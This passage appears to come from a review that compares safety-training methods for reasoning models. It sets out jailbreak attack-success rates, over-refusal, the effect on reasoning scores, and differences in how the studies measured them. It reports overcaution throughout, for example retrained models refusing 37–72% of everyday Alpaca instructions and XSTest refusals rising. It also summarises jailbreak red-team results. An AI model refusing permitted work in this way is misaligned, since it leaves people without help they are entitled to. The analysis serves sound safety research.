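On Qwen3-8B, SafeKey cut attack success by 30.6 points, but lowering the cut-off alone would have had almost exactly the same effect. On Phi-4-Reasoning, it raised the cut-off slightly. On the fourth model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, STAR-1 also mostly lowered the cut-off. It cut attack success from 70.6% to 39.2% but raised over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.8%, so $d$ rose only from 0.26 to 0.28. SafeKey raised over-refusal on that model to 36.9%. The clearest improvement in judgement was STAR-1's on Phi-4-Reasoning, and it was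 modest. None of the nine defences that Ri and colleagues tested lowered both attack success and over-refusal on any of the four models.

GPT-OSS-20B got worse at separating the two kinds of prompt. OpenAI had already trained it to reason about a safety policy, and both methods replaced some of that reasoning with DeepSeek-R1's. The model answered nearly three times as many harmful prompts as before, even though every harmful example in its new training data had a safe response. ThinkSafe, which trains a model on its own reasoning traces, lowered attack success on GPT-OSS-20B to 18.8%. This is consistent with DeepSeek-R1's traces having made the model less safe, but ThinkSafe also differs from the two methods in other ways.

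The table doesn't isolate the effect of adding SafeKey's extra losses to STAR-1, because Ri and colleagues trained the two methods on different data. They trained STAR-1 on its 1,000 harmful examples and SafeKey on the released mixture of 1,915, which includes harmless prompts. STAR-1's team had found that training on the harmful prompts alone produces more over-refusal, so it is unsurprising that STAR-1 over-refused more than SafeKey in three of the four models. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, trained the baseline on the same data as SafeKey.

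The length of training also differed. Five passes over 1,000 examples at batch sizes of 256 to 640 give only about 8 to 20 parameter updates. SafeKey had ten passes on every model except Olmo, or roughly 30 to 75 updates. The data may have differed too. The appendix describes STAR-1 as prompts from one source, PKU-SafeRLHF, with reasoning in the style of GPT-4, whereas STAR-1 drew on 18 sources and used DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. This may only be an error in the appendix's description.

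### Effects on the first token and on changes of stance

Ri and colleagues also repeated their probe and their stance-change test on the trained models. After STAR-1 or SafeKey training, the hidden state at the first token of the trace predicted the outcome less well, with AUROC falling by 0.11 on average. The traces contained fewer changes of stance, but the number that affected the answer stayed about the same. The share of changes that affected the answer therefore rose only because the total fell.

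One reading of the lower AUROC is that the text of the trace now has more influence on the outcome, as SafeKey intends. It could also follow from the cut-off moving. If half of the prompts have a probability $a$ of refusal, above one half, and the other half have $1-a$, the perfect probe in the earlier example has an AUROC of

$$a^2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2a(1-a) = a$$

where the first term covers pairs that it ranks correctly and the second covers ties. If training moves the odds from 90:10 to 79:21, the AUROC falls by 0.11 although the probe reads the state as well as ever. A model that used to comply almost always and now refuses about half of the time probably has more prompts near even odds. In those cases the trace does settle more outcomes, but perhaps only because the prompt settles fewer.

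Training on a model's own traces had the opposite effect. After ThinkSafe or STAIR, the first token predicted the outcome about as well as before, and changes of stance that affected the answer became rarer. Neither kind of training consistently made the models' deliberation more effective. For SafeKey, this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the stance-change test usually misses the effect of the key sentence.

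*ReasoningGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the position used in SafeKey, though it tested inserted text without retraining the model. The team inserted a safety reminder into the 8B distilled model's traces at the start, after the first sentence, or at a point located from the model's attention, usually the end of the restatement. The paper gives two scores for each test. On SorryBench, the model fulfilled 4% and 24% of harmful requests with the reminder at the start, 18% and 45% with it after the first sentence, and 4% and 16% with it at the attention-based point. On XSTest, the F1 scores were only 0.37 and 0.56 with the reminder at the start, compared with 0.89 and 0.81 at the attention-based point. A reminder after the restatement therefore seems to do less damage to harmless requests than one before it. However, the team was testing its own way of choosing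 the point.

### SafeKey in ThinkSafe's comparison

*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues) is based on the idea that training data from another model pulls a reasoning model away from its usual way of writing. The team therefore has the reasoning model generate its own training data. For harmful prompts, they tell it that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then record its trace and answer. For harmless prompts, it answers without any added instruction. A Llama Guard model discards unsafe responses, and the team trains the reasoning model on the rest, with the added instruction removed.

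The theory behind this is short. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over responses to a prompt, $\alpha$ the probability that the guard accepts a response, and $p^+$ the model's distribution restricted to accepted responses. For any distribution $r$ that contains only accepted responses,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log\alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is zero only when $r = p^+$, so the model's own accepted responses are the closest safe target. If the guard accepts half of them, the sum of the two terms is at least 0.69, and it is usually larger for another model's responses. The refusal instruction shifts the distribution, so ThinkSafe's targets aren't exactly optimal on harmful prompts either. Being close to the original model doesn't guarantee safety, but it should help preserve reasoning.

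The team compared its method with STAR-1 and SafeKey on seven models. The table averages the harmful-response rates on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, as judged by Llama Guard 3. Over-refusal is the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that a model refuses, and the reasoning score is the average across four math and science tests. Each cell lists results for the untrained model, then STAR-1, then SafeKey.

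| Model | Harmful responses | XSTest refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.6% / 48.4% / 54.2% | 5.2% / 22.4% / 18.4% | 45.0 / 41.7 / 42.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6% / 30.6% / 38.0% | 1.2% / 10.8% / 8.8% | 64.9 / 65.0 / 62.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% / 24.9% / 22.8% | 0.8% / 6.8% / 0.8% | 74.5 / 74.6 / 75.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% / 18.3% / 20.2% | 0.4% / 6.8% / 8.8% | 76.1 / 78.6 / 78.9 |
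| 1.5B distilled | 67.0% / 63.1% / 59.9% | 0.0% / 1.2% / 3.6% | 53.8 / 52.2 / 51.9 |
| 7B distilled | 57.9% / 49.9% / 41.7% | 1.2% / 2.4% / 7.2% | 69.2 / 68.2 / 67.9 |
| 8B distilled | 52.0% / 14.1% / 25.1% | 0.4% / 12.0% / 8.0% | 67.7 / 64.5 / 62.9 |

SafeKey made all seven models safer, but it beat STAR-1 on only three of them. On average, its harmful response rate was 1.8 points higher than STAR-1's. SafeKey's strongest result was on Qwen3-4B, where it beat STAR-1 in all three columns.

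ThinkSafe's own method reduced harmful responses on Qwen3-8B to 5.6% while refusing only 1.2% of XSTest prompts. On the 8B distilled model, 24.9% of responses were still harmful, much worse than with STAR-1. When the team removed the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals, safety worsened sharply in the 7B and 8B distilled models but improved slightly in Qwen3-0.6B, so the benefit of reasoning before refusing depends on the model.

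The baselines in this comparison were probably undertrained. ThinkSafe used LoRA for every method and adapted only part of the attention weights, whereas the original STAR-1 and SafeKey recipes change all parameters. STAR-1's results on the 7B distilled model show how much such choices can matter. In ThinkSafe's version, the model still gave harmful responses to 47.9% of StrongREJECT prompts and refused 2.4% of XSTest. *First Token Matters* reported 0.2% and 41.6% for the same model and method. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) also found heavy over-refusal in a STAR-1 version of the 7B model, which refused 36.4% of XSTest, up from 1.6% before training. ThinkSafe's version looks like a model that training barely changed.

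### SafeKey with its official code

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues) comes closest to repeating SafeKey's claim of a gain over STAR-1. The team reproduced both methods from their official code and configurations on three Qwen3 models. Averaged over five safety tests, attack success was:

| Model | Untrained | STAR-1 | SafeKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 16.2% | 9.4% |
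| Qwen3-14B | 36.3% | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.8% | 14.9% | 9.6% |

SafeKey's advantage of 5.3 to 9.4 points is close to the 6.5 to 7.8 points that Zhou and colleagues reported on other models, but it reduced reasoning scores more than in their tests. On the 8B model, the average reasoning score fell from 81.3 to 73.5 with SafeKey and to 79.6 with STAR-1. SafeKey's GPQA-Diamond score fell from 57.3% to 41.9%, whereas it rose from 50.7% to 59.9% in ThinkSafe's LoRA version of the same model. LoRA changes the model less, which may both protect reasoning and limit the safety gain. This comparison doesn't include a test on harmless prompts, so part of SafeKey's advantage could come from refusing more prompts of every kind.

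SafeKey's WildJailbreak and PAIR results are probably swapped. For the 8B model, its attack success is listed as 8.5% on WildJailbreak and 13.2% on PAIR. All the other methods' WildJailbreak figures are multiples of 1/250, and nearly all of their PAIR figures are multiples of 1/82. For all three models, SafeKey's figures fit these numbers of prompts only if its two columns are swapped. Swapping them doesn't change the averages, but SafeKey's attack success on WildJailbreak for the 8B model would then be 13.2%, compared with 38.8% for the untrained model.

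*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) ran a smaller retest on AdvBench requests, with and without attacks. STAR-1 defended against every plain request but failed against 13.3% of attacks on average, compared with 2.7% for the method the paper proposes.

### Reasoning-to-Defend on reasoning models

Zhu and colleagues tested Reasoning-to-Defend mostly on chat models. Chen and colleagues used its released code to train six reasoning models as a baseline for their own method, PreSafe. They therefore had an interest in the outcome, and their judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, differs from those in the original study. In the table, results for transferred attacks are averaged over PAIR, GCG and JailbreakChat, and the last column gives the share of 500 everyday Alpaca instructions that the model refused. Each cell lists the result before Reasoning-to-Defend training, then the result after it.

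| Model | Transferred attacks | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Alpaca refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B distilled | 58.1% / 4.9% | 66.0% / 16.3% | 64.4% / 65.0% | 4.0% / 38.2% |
| 8B distilled | 54.5% / 10.5% | 52.9% / 8.1% | 59.2% / 61.6% | 4.4% / 44.8% |
| 14B distilled | 47.3% / 1.8% | 50.6% / 5.8% | 54.0% / 42.9% | 7.8% / 37.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.0% / 29.9% | 26.0% / 9.4% | 54.0% / 52.8% | 16.8% / 50.0% |
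| Qwen3-8B | 56.1% / 1.6% | 26.4% / 1.5% | 51.2% / 32.6% | 11.8% / 71.8% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 64.3% / 14.2% | 67.0% / 16.0% | 61.6% / 60.2% | 9.0% / 37.6% |

Retraining reproduced much of the original result on transferred attacks. Their average success rate fell from 56.6% to 10.5%, compared with a fall from 61.1% to 5.3% in Zhu and colleagues' tests on chat models. But on WildJailbreak, the success rate changed by less than 3 points for four of the six models, and for the 7B distilled model it rose from 64.4% to 65.0%, a difference of one or two prompts out of 250. This contrast may be because the training requests overlap with JailbreakBench's, while WildJailbreak's are probably less familiar to the models.

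The last column is hard to believe. Reasoning-to-Defend trains on Alpaca instructions with helpful answers, so the models had probably seen most of the test instructions with an answer attached, yet they refused 37% to 72% of them. Four of the six models refused these everyday instructions more often than WildJailbreak's harmful prompts. Either the models completely failed to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, or there was a fault in the retraining or the judging. For instance, the judge might have counted traces full of [RETHINK] tags as refusals, in which case the low attack success rates would also make the method look safer than it is.

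The retrained 7B model also lost reasoning ability. Its AIME score fell from 50.0% to 30.7%, MATH-500 from 89.8% to 84.4% and GPQA-Diamond from 42.2% to 35.8%. A likely cause is that the method trains on short traces for everyday instructions. Zhu and colleagues' main tests could hardly have revealed this loss because they used chat models, which don't produce long reasoning traces.

### Why the figures disagree

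The untrained Qwen3-8B model appears in several of these studies, so its rates show how much the measure alone can matter:

| Study | What counts as a successful attack | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ThinkSafe* | Llama Guard 3 labels the response harmful | 4.5% | 38.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 finds that the model didn't refuse | 26.4% | 51.2% |
| Ri and colleagues | Four guardrail models vote that it complied | 30.1% | 85.7% |

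The sampled prompts differ too, but ThinkSafe's WildJailbreak percentages are consistent with a set of 2,000 prompts, as many as Ri and colleagues used. Most of the gap between 38.4% and 85.7% therefore probably comes from the difference in measures.

A model can go along with a disguised request without producing anything dangerous. Suppose 100 answers to jailbreaks include 30 refusals, 40 harmless stories, 15 answers with some prohibited content and 15 that do what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is 70% by a refusal vote and about 30% by a judge of harmful content, while SafeKey's harmfulness rate, which counts only the worst score, is 15%. If training turns the last 15 answers into harmless stories, the three rates become 70%, 15% and 0%. SafeKey could therefore show a large gain on its own measure and none on a refusal vote. Its own scores suggest most of the improved responses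 became refusals or close to it, so this difference in measures can explain only part of the disagreement.

The choice of harmless prompts matters just as much. With the same judges, untrained GPT-OSS-20B refused 7.9% of XSTest and 58.1% of OR-Bench's hard subset, while Phi-4-Reasoning refused 11.1% and 45.8%. A method that seems to cause almost no over-refusal on XSTest can therefore show a lot of it on the harder set. Ri and colleagues chose hard prompts because their better-aligned models already refused most of the harmful requests in the standard benchmarks.

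The models also differed in how safe they were before retraining. SafeKey's team began with distilled models that had little safety training. In ThinkSafe's tests, SafeKey cut the rate of harmful responses by 26.9 points on the 8B distilled model but by only 5.8 points on Qwen3-8B, whose initial rate was half as high. GPT-OSS-20B had the most careful safety training of all these models, so it had the most safety to lose.

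Within each study, a trained model can be compared fairly with its untrained version because the judge and prompts stay the same. A fair comparison between methods also needs the same training data and a similar amount of training. The STAR-1 baseline in Zhou and colleagues' SafeKey study meets that standard, and ThinkSafe's may, since its team describes SafeKey as using STAR-1's dataset. The two studies share two base models. On the 7B distilled model, SafeKey was about 8 points ahead of the STAR-1 baseline in both studies. On the 8B model, it was 6.9 points ahead in its own team's tests and 11.0 points behind in ThinkSafe's.
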